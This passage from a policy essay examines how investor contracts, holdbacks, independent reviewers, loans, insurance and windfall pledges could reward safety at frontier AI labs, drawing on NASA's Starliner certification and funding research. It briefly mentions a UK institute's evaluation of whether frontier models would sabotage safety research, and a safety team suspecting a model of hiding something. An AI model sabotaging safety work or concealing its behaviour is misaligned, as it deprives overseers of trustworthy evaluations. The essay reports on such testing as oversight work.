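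The contract could penalize a lab more for hiding an incident than for reporting it. Suppose the lab loses $4 million of the holdback for an incident it reports promptly, and all $10 million if it hides the incident and is found out. Hiding then saves money on average only if the chance of discovery is below 40%. The chance is probably higher than that for incidents that customers can see, but for incidents inside the lab it may depend on whether employees can safely report them to the reviewer.

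### NASA's gate for Starliner

A lab and its investor can reasonably choose the reviewer for a capability milestone together, because the lab wants to pass and the investor may prefer not to pay. But they may agree on a lenient reviewer for a safety milestone, since both may profit from an early release while other people suffer the harm. A third party should choose the reviewer for safety milestones, or a public body should do the review.

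There is a precedent for using a public body. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues) describes how the AI Security Institute tested whether four frontier models would sabotage safety research, and found no confirmed cases. One of the models was an early version of Claude Opus 4.5 that Anthropic had not yet released. Such institutes may lack the staff to review every tranche, and labs now give them access voluntarily. A contract could make access compulsory and pay for the extra staff.

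A public body may also have its own reasons to want a project to pass a safety review, as NASA did with its commercial crew programme. In 2014 NASA gave Boeing a fixed-price contract worth $4.2 billion and SpaceX one worth $2.6 billion to develop spacecraft and fly astronauts to the International Space Station. NASA was both the customer and the payer, and it also had to certify each spacecraft as safe enough for people before regular crewed flights could begin.

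NASA's inspector general warned about the programme several times. *NASA's Management of Crew Transportation to the International Space Station* (2019) found that NASA had let both companies postpone showing that some components worked, which they had planned to do on uncrewed test flights. The report said this might increase the risk of a serious failure. NASA had also agreed to pay Boeing $287.2 million above its fixed prices, partly to keep a second supplier, and had begun one of those payments a year earlier than it needed to.

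In June 2024 Boeing's Starliner carried two astronauts to the International Space Station on a test flight. Its propulsion system partly failed on the way, and NASA brought the astronauts home in a SpaceX capsule. Nobody was hurt, but NASA (2026) later gave the flight its most serious accident classification because of what could have happened. According to The Space Review, NASA's head, Jared Isaacman, said at the announcement that witnesses had often believed the programme's managers "could only succeed if Starliner launched".

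The managers also lacked information. SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA Classifies Starliner CFT as Type-A Mishap, Leadership Changes Coming* quotes Isaacman as saying that NASA's "limited-touch" approach to the contract left it without the knowledge to certify the craft confidently. NASASpaceflight (2026) reports that Isaacman admitted NASA bore much of the responsibility because it had approved exceptions to its requirements and accepted the vehicle. NASA OIG's *NASA's Commercial Crew Program Faces Schedule Delays, Cost Increases, and Safety Challenges* (June 2026) reports that NASA didn't even use its contractual right to see Boeing's simulator training data.

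The certification requirement did work in one important respect, because NASA still hasn't certified Boeing's Starliner. Certification probably won't come before 2027, and Starliner's next flight will carry cargo instead of astronauts. SpaceX was certified in 2020 under the same kind of contract and has since flown 12 crewed missions, so fixed prices alone don't explain Starliner's problems. A more likely explanation is that NASA trusted Boeing's long experience too much and was reluctant to lose its second supplier.

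NASA paid Boeing for Starliner before it had the safety evidence. The NASA OIG report questions $127.9 million of payments, after finding that NASA had approved further Starliner flights too early. As quoted by Zimmerman (2026) in *NASA's IG*, the report recommends that NASA "defer payments, including partial or advanced payments" for a later mission's milestones until Starliner is certified. NASA accepted this and the report's other recommendations, according to Howell (2026) in *NASA audit puts Boeing's Starliner under an even bigger microscope*. Ex Terra JSC's *NASA OIG* reports that NASA also approved partial milestone payments to two spacesuit makers in 2023, which the inspector general regarded as a departure from their fixed-price contracts.

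An AI lab's investor could easily end up in NASA's position. A cloud company that needs the lab as a customer has a reason to pay before the lab passes the gate, much as Amazon apparently paid OpenAI before it had to. The Starliner case also shows why the payer shouldn't decide what counts as an incident. NASA took 21 months to classify the test flight as a serious accident, and by then a two-year holdback would have had only three months left.

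### Directors who can afford to miss a payment

A contract can also change who makes decisions, instead of attaching safety conditions to money. Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust a growing right to elect directors, as Augment noted before the stock market listing. The five trustees can also remove the directors they elect. Anthropic says in its prospectus that the trustees are meant to have expertise in fields such as AI safety and national security.

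Trustees who lose nothing when Anthropic misses a tranche of funding can appoint directors who are willing to forgo it. Directors can also act on evidence that wouldn't satisfy a court, such as a safety team's strong suspicion that a model is hiding something. A safety condition on payment can't be based on suspicion, because it requires a result that somebody can check.

The arrangement works only if the directors hear about the problem and are willing to act. They must also consider shareholders' interests, and Mowshowitz's objection that the founders and employees can together overrule the Trust applies here too. An investor could strengthen the directors' position by requiring that, if a model fails its review, only directors without a financial stake can approve its release. Venture capitalists already protect their money in a similar way, by taking voting control of a company if its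 profits fall below a threshold.

### Why would an investor agree?

An investor with a large stake in a lab has some reason to want a safety gate. An investor whose shares are worth $50 billion would lose $10 billion if a serious incident cut their value by a fifth. A gate that lowered the chance of such an incident from 5% to 3% would save that investor $200 million on average, which might justify a short delay. An investor with $500 million of shares would save only $2 million, hardly enough to pay for the lawyers and the review. Neither calculation includes harm to outsiders, so even the large investor would want a weaker gate than the public would.

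A gate can also help an investor judge a lab before investing. In the test with three hidden flaws, a careful lab would lose less than $1 million of its $30 million on average, while a careless one would lose about $27 million. A lab that readily accepts the test is therefore more likely to be careful.

Competition between investors makes gates harder to impose. A lab that would otherwise skimp on testing has to spend $6 million on it and still take a small risk of failing, so it would want about $7 million more before it preferred $30 million with a gate to $30 million without one. A lab that would test properly anyway would want less than $1 million more. Investors would therefore pay least for a gate at the labs that would test properly without one. Anthropic has so much cash and so many willing investors that nobody could force a gate on it, though its leaders might offer one. OpenAI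 needs new money, so its investors have a better chance of getting a gate if they don't undercut one another.

A lab may fear that an investor who regrets the deal will use the safety condition as an excuse not to pay. An independent reviewer is the main protection against that. Some lenders already adjust a loan's interest rate depending on whether the borrower meets certain targets. This works more like a bonus than a condition of payment, and it gives lenders less power to cut off the money.

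### A model clause

The following clause combines these terms for a $600 million tranche. A real contract would need longer definitions, especially of "severe".

1. The investor will pay the lab $600 million if the lab's model reaches the capability target by 30 June and passes a safety review by 30 September. If the reviewer confirms a severe flaw, the September date moves by the time needed to repair it, up to six months.
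2. A public testing institute will carry out the review or, if it declines, choose another reviewer. The fee will be the same whatever the result. The lab will give the reviewer the version it plans to release and access to the model's internals.
3. The model passes once the lab has completed the attached list of tests, found at least two of the three flaws that the reviewer hid in copies of the model, and repaired every severe flaw that anyone found in the model itself.
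4. Within ten days of a pass, the investor will pay the lab $400 million and place $200 million with a bank for two years. The lab loses $80 million of this for a severe incident that it reports within three days, and all of it for one that it hides. The reviewer decides what counts as a severe incident.
5. If the model fails, only directors with no financial stake in the lab may approve its release.
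6. The investor may not pay early. The lab and the investor may not change or waive this clause without the reviewer's written consent.

The last term is included because the parties to a contract can normally agree to change it, and here both might want to. It can't stop the investor from giving the lab the same money through a new funding round with no gate. A rich lab could also forgo the $600 million and release the model anyway, in which case only the fifth term would restrict it.

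## Could patient, cheaper or insured money reward safety instead?

Patient funding gives a lab time for safety research, but no reason to choose it over other slow research. Cheaper loans for safer labs would give it a reason, but the usual discount is smaller than what a large lab could earn by releasing a model a week early. Insurers could charge a lab for the risk it poses to outsiders, but only for damage up to the policy limit, which is far below the cost of a catastrophe. Giving away part of an extreme profit could make labs less reckless in trying to win, though only if rivals give away far more than the 5% of its shares that Anthropic has put into a public benefit fund.

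### Scientists with time to fail

In 1980 the geneticist Mario Capecchi asked the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) to fund three projects. The reviewers liked two of them and advised him to drop the third, a method for altering chosen genes in mammalian cells. He put almost all his effort into it anyway, knowing he would lose his funding if he had no strong results in time. The method worked, and he shared a Nobel Prize for it in 2007.

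*Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) tested whether scientists take such chances more often when failure is penalized less, as Manso's theory predicts. It compared NIH grants with appointments at the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a research charity. An NIH grant typically lasts three to five years, pays for a project with set deliverables, and is hard to renew after a failure. The institute usually appoints scientists for five years and lets them change projects. If it ends an appointment, it keeps paying for another two years. Its first review is also lenient. About 16% of scientists lost their appointments at that review, and their recent results did little to predict which ones. At the second review, 28% lost their appointments, and results did help predict which ones.

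Howard Hughes chooses outstanding scientists, who would probably have done well on any funding. To allow for this, Azoulay and colleagues took these steps:

1. They took 73 scientists whom Howard Hughes appointed between 1993 and 1995, and 393 scientists in the same fields who had won prestigious early-career prizes but still needed ordinary grants.
2. They estimated each scientist's chance of a Howard Hughes appointment from earlier successful papers, funding, career stage and similar facts. They dropped 49 people who had no close counterpart in the other group.
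3. They gave more weight to the prize winners who most resembled the Howard Hughes scientists.
4. They compared how much each group's output changed after the appointments.

The Howard Hughes scientists published 39% more papers than the comparison group, and almost twice as many that ranked among the most cited 1%. They also published 35% more papers that did worse than anything they had written before. The extra failures suggest they were taking more risks, and are hard to explain if Howard Hughes had simply picked future stars. The gap in output took four or five years to appear, so a lab with a milestone due in 12 to 18 months would have lost its payment long before then.

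The Howard Hughes scientists also had larger budgets, and they published no more papers per dollar than the others. The charity may have been good at spotting people who were about to try something new, and matching scientists on their past records can't rule that out. Still, this is fairly good evidence that patient funding encourages exploration. It isn't evidence that patient funding encourages safety, because citations measure how useful or interesting other scientists find a result, regardless of the harm it might do. A lab with five years of secure funding could spend them learning how to inspect its models, or developing a training method that nobody knows how to control.

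Among AI labs, Safe Superintelligence comes closest to a test of patient money. Ilya Sutskever co-founded it in June 2024, after leaving OpenAI, and announced that its business model would protect safety work from short-term commercial pressure. By April 2025 it had reportedly raised about $3 billion without selling a product, and no milestones on that money are known. But by the end of 2025 it had published no safety policy, test results or model, so outsiders couldn't tell how it divided its effort between safety and capabilities. Patient money in general has this drawback, because a lab that never has to show its work to customers or new investors also gives independent testers less to examine.

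### Does a stock market listing make a lab less patient?

Selling shares to the public gives a company money without milestones, but also a share price that moves every day. Bernstein (2015), in *Does Going Public Affect Innovation?*, compared American companies that listed with companies that applied to list and then withdrew. Weak companies may be more likely to withdraw, so he used the movement of the Nasdaq share index in the two months after each application, because a falling index leads some companies to withdraw for reasons unrelated to their research.

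Going public made little difference to how many patents a company obtained, but the quality of those patents, measured by how often later patents cited them, fell by about 40%. Inventors left, and those who stayed produced less original work, while the companies bought more technology from outside. Safety research could suffer a similar loss of staff, because going public lets employees sell their shares, and some may then no longer need the job. Research on a lab's own unreleased models would be the hardest to buy from outside.

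Bernstein found a weaker effect where the chief executive also chaired the board and was therefore harder to remove. That is encouraging for Anthropic, because public shareholders can't replace its board. The founders' special share decides three of the seven seats and the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects the other four, according to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026).

The listing also replaced some conditional money with cash. Google and AMD bought $12.5 billion of shares in a private sale alongside it, and Zinner reports that this reduced their conditional financing commitments by the same amount. AMD's conditions concerned the delivery and use of its chips. Anthropic expected to keep about $117 billion from the two sales, but $70.7 billion of its spending commitments fall due in the year after September 2026. At that rate, the new money would last about 20 months if Anthropic had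 no revenue, which is shorter than the wait for results in the Howard Hughes study.

So far the listing hasn't obviously made Anthropic rush. Sellers (2026) reports in *Anthropic slams the brakes on AI development (again). Should we be worried?* that by the end of November, Anthropic had delayed training its next model and called for mandatory checks on AI. The delay is hard to reconcile with Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, that Anthropic would slow down only if the rest of the industry did. But Anthropic took these steps within days of the listing, and the changes that Bernstein measured took years, so it may be too early to see the listing's effect.

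### Loans that cost less for safer labs

A company can spend the money from a sustainability-linked loan or bond on anything, but the interest rate depends on whether the company meets a target, such as cutting its emissions. Missing the target commonly adds 0.25 percentage points to the rate. A lender could offer a lab similar terms, such as a lower rate if the lab gives outside testers a month with every new model.

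A penalty of 0.25 percentage points on a $10 billion loan comes to $25 million a year. Anthropic took in that much about every three hours in the third quarter, when its revenue was running at $68 billion a year. If a new model raised that revenue by 5%, each week of earlier release would bring in about $65 million. Even if Anthropic kept only half of that after costs, one week would more than cover the penalty for a year.

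The penalty would have to be about 1.4 percentage points for a year to match what Anthropic would gain by releasing the model a month early. Lenders can write terms that large. The interest rate on Anthropic's notes to Broadcom rises by four percentage points during a Breach Period, which would cost $400 million a year on $10 billion. Nothing suggests that the breach is related to safety, but the notes show that a supplier can demand a large penalty when its own money is at risk.

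A small penalty did not keep the Italian power company Enel to its emissions target. Enel promised bondholders that by the end of 2023 it would emit no more than 148 grams of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour of electricity. It emitted 160 grams, and blamed government measures that kept coal plants running during the energy crisis. The interest rate on the affected bonds rose by 0.25 percentage points, or €2.5 million a year for every €1 billion borrowed. The penalty took effect without a lawsuit, and Enel couldn't rewrite the target when it became inconvenient, the way Anthropic rewrote its promise to pause training. But the penalty was too small to change how a company runs its power stations in a gas shortage.

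Many borrowers have also chosen targets that were easy to meet. In 2022 Bloomberg examined more than 100 sustainability-linked bonds and judged that most had climate targets that were weak, irrelevant or already met. In 2023 Britain's Financial Conduct Authority complained of weak incentives and conflicts of interest in the market for sustainability-linked loans. A lab could likewise choose an easy target, such as publishing a safety report that it already publishes.

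A penalty that looks large may cost little. *Structural Loopholes in Sustainability-Linked Bonds* (Ul Haq and Doumbia, 2022) found signs that some companies paired high penalties with late target dates, or kept the right to repay early. If a ten-year, $10 billion bond tests its target after eight years, a borrower that misses it pays the extra 0.25 percentage points for only two years, a total of $50 million. If the borrower can repay the bond at that point, it can avoid the penalty entirely. *Who Pays for Sustainability?* (Kölbel and Lambillon, 2022) found that companies often saved more from the lower initial interest rate than the maximum penalty for missing the target.

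The lender is also a poor judge of the result, because it collects more interest if the lab fails but may still want the lab's business next year. The extra interest goes to the lender, not to anyone the lab has endangered. The contract could send that money to an independent testing institute instead, which would pay for more testing without changing the lab's incentive.

### What would an insurer charge?

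Insurance can put a price on harm to outsiders, which a lab's investors mostly ignore. In the earlier example, a lab chooses between an existing recipe with a 2% chance of doing $1 billion of damage and a new design with a 0.5% chance. If the law made the lab liable for the damage and required it to insure the full $1 billion, the insurer would have to charge at least $20 million for the existing recipe and $5 million for the new design. At those premiums, the lab would save $15 million by choosing the safer design.

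The saving disappears if the insurer can't tell the designs apart. If it charged $12.5 million for either, the lab would gain nothing by choosing the new design, and would worry less about an accident because the insurer would pay. Car insurers can learn from millions of past crashes, but frontier models have no such record, so an AI insurer would have to inspect each one, much like the reviewer of a safety gate. It would have more reason than an investor to be strict, because it loses money if a dangerous model passes and gains nothing from an early launch.

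In 2026, however, many insurers are moving away from covering AI. More general and professional liability policies are excluding it, according to Lucas (2026), in *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI*. Other policies don't mention AI, which could leave businesses arguing over claims after a loss (Rosanes, 2026, *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered*). Allen (2026), in *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, wants the US government to help build a market for AI insurance, mainly so that more businesses will use AI.

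Some specialised cover exists. The reinsurer Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018, and in 2025 insurers at Lloyd's of London began to cover losses from faulty chatbots. These policies mainly protect businesses that use AI against everyday errors. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI itself had up to $300 million of cover for new AI risks, though one of the newspaper's sources put the figure much lower. With a $300 million limit, the safer design in the example would save the lab $4.5 million in premiums instead of $15 million. That is less than the $6 million a lab saved by skimping on tests in the safety gate example.

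Anthropic's insurance did not fully cover its $1.5 billion copyright settlement, according to Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*. In the filing, Anthropic also warns that a catastrophic AI incident could exceed what insurers can cover, and discloses uncapped indemnities, which are promises to bear another party's losses without limit. These promises give Anthropic a reason to prevent the harms they cover, but members of the public harmed by a model have no such contract.

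Suppose a model has a 0.1% chance each year of doing $1 trillion of damage. The expected harm is $1 billion a year, but an insurer whose policy stops at $300 million expects to pay only $300,000 a year, so the premium would reflect about 0.03% of the expected harm. Raising the limit helps only up to a point, since even Anthropic's cash after its listing and private share sale, roughly $250 billion, would cover only about a quarter of the damage. Insurers also have to worry that, unlike a house fire, one flaw in a model could cause thousands of claims at once, because so many businesses use the same few models.

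One proposal is for the labs to insure each other. *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Dattani, Trout and Kvist, 2026) argues that courts are too slow and that most cases settle without an expert investigation. It proposes that frontier labs own a joint insurer that would enforce standards, review accidents and fund shared safety research. If three labs split a $300 million loss equally, each would pay $100 million even if a rival caused it, so each would have a reason to check on the others. Dattani and Kvist co-founded a company that sells AI insurance, so they have a commercial interest in the idea.

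American nuclear power already works partly this way. Each operator must buy about $500 million of private cover, and all of them must contribute after a serious accident at any reactor, which makes about $16 billion available. But a similar pool for frontier AI would include only a handful of labs, whereas the nuclear pool covers more than 90 reactors. The labs might also agree on lenient standards that suited them all. And US law caps the nuclear operators' liability at the size of the pool, so they don't have to pay for damage beyond that amount.

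The law professor Gabriel Weil has proposed a way to charge for disasters that no company could pay for. Courts would award extra damages for smaller accidents that could have been far worse. If accidents of a certain kind were 100 times as common as the $1 trillion disaster they could have become, each would carry $10 billion in extra damages, which Anthropic could pay. A lab would then have a reason to prevent the smaller accidents as well as the disaster. But a judge would have to estimate how close an accident came to a catastrophe that has never happened, and the catastrophe might come first. Labs might also hide small accidents, as they might with a holdback.

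### Giving away part of the prize

Labs racing to build the first very powerful AI might rush less if the winner had to share its profits. Under a Windfall Clause, which O'Keefe and colleagues proposed in 2020, a lab promises in advance to give a large part of any extremely large profit to good causes. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds this promise to Armstrong and colleagues' model of the race.

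In the version of the race where every team knows how capable the others are, the leader chooses the safety level

s = Δ/e

or full safety if that comes to more than 1. Here Δ is its lead over the second team, and e is again the teams' enmity, on a scale from 0 to 1. If every team has pledged a share τ of the prize, the safety level becomes

s = Δ/(λe), where λ = (1 − τ)/(1 − τd)

and d is how much the teams mind the money going to good causes, on the same scale as e. A larger pledge makes λ smaller, which has the same effect as making the rivals less hostile. A team that loses the race still sees part of the prize go to something it values, so it has less reason to take risks to win.

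The table uses a lead of 0.3, an enmity of 0.5 and a d of 0.4. The last column sets the whole prize at 100 and accounts for the donation and the chance of disaster, which would destroy the prize.

| Share that every team pledges | Chance of disaster | Leader's expected gain |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 40% | 60 |
| 5% | 38% | 61 |
| 20% | 31% | 63 |
| 50% | 4% | 77 |
| 53% | 0% | 79 |

The leader does better by giving away half the prize than by keeping it all, because it is then much more likely to have a prize at all. Bova and colleagues find that labs gain from signing such a pledge in a wide range of cases, especially when the race is dangerous. But if they sign before anyone knows who is ahead, only a pledge of the entire windfall guarantees full safety.

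The result also depends on labs agreeing about the danger. A lab that thought a disaster impossible would see only the cost of the donation and wouldn't sign. In the model, the clause takes effect only once every competitor has joined, so a single refusal would block it. A winner might also break its promise, since a company rich enough to owe a windfall might be powerful enough to obstruct the courts.

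In October 2026 Anthropic announced the Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, which has some features of a Windfall Clause. Anthropic put 5% of its shares into the fund, about 847 million shares, worth about $70 billion at the listing price of $83. Handing over shares now is more convincing than promising future profits, but the fund is a company that Anthropic wholly owns. According to the prospectus, quoted in Token Runner's *Five Percent, If* (2026), Anthropic's board will decide how to distribute the money until it approves a governance structure.

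The board may add up to 2% more each time the share price rises 50% above the last milestone, starting from the listing price. The first milestone is $124.50 and the second is $186.75. The price must close above the milestone on at least 90 of 120 trading days, so a brief jump after a product launch won't count. But the fund still grows when investors expect more profit, whether or not the company has become safer. A director who cares about the fund's causes therefore has another reason to want fast growth.

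Reducing the incentive to rush isn't the fund's stated purpose. Anthropic gives AI's effect on jobs as an example of what the fund might address, and *Anthropic, OpenAI outline plans to share AI wealth with public* (Pollard and Grantham-Philips, 2026) reports that both companies present such plans as a response to disruption of people's work. In the model, a 5% pledge by every lab lowers the chance of disaster only from 40% to 38%, and Anthropic's pledge binds only Anthropic. The pledge may restrain Anthropic less than the model implies, because a company that chooses where its fund's money goes loses little by giving to it. Any reduction in rushing would have to come from rivals minding less if Anthropic won.

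Larger amounts are already committed to public purposes. Anthropic says roughly 20% of its shares will go to the public good, counting its co-founders' pledges to give away 80% of their holdings and a matching scheme for staff. The OpenAI Foundation held about 26% of OpenAI after the 2025 restructuring. If every frontier lab matched those shares, and each broadly approved of how the others would spend the money, the 20% row of the table would roughly apply, putting the chance of disaster at 31% instead of 40%. But Google and Meta have made no comparable pledge, and OpenAI and Anthropic have continued to compete hard with these stakes in place, perhaps because each thinks the world would be better off if it won.
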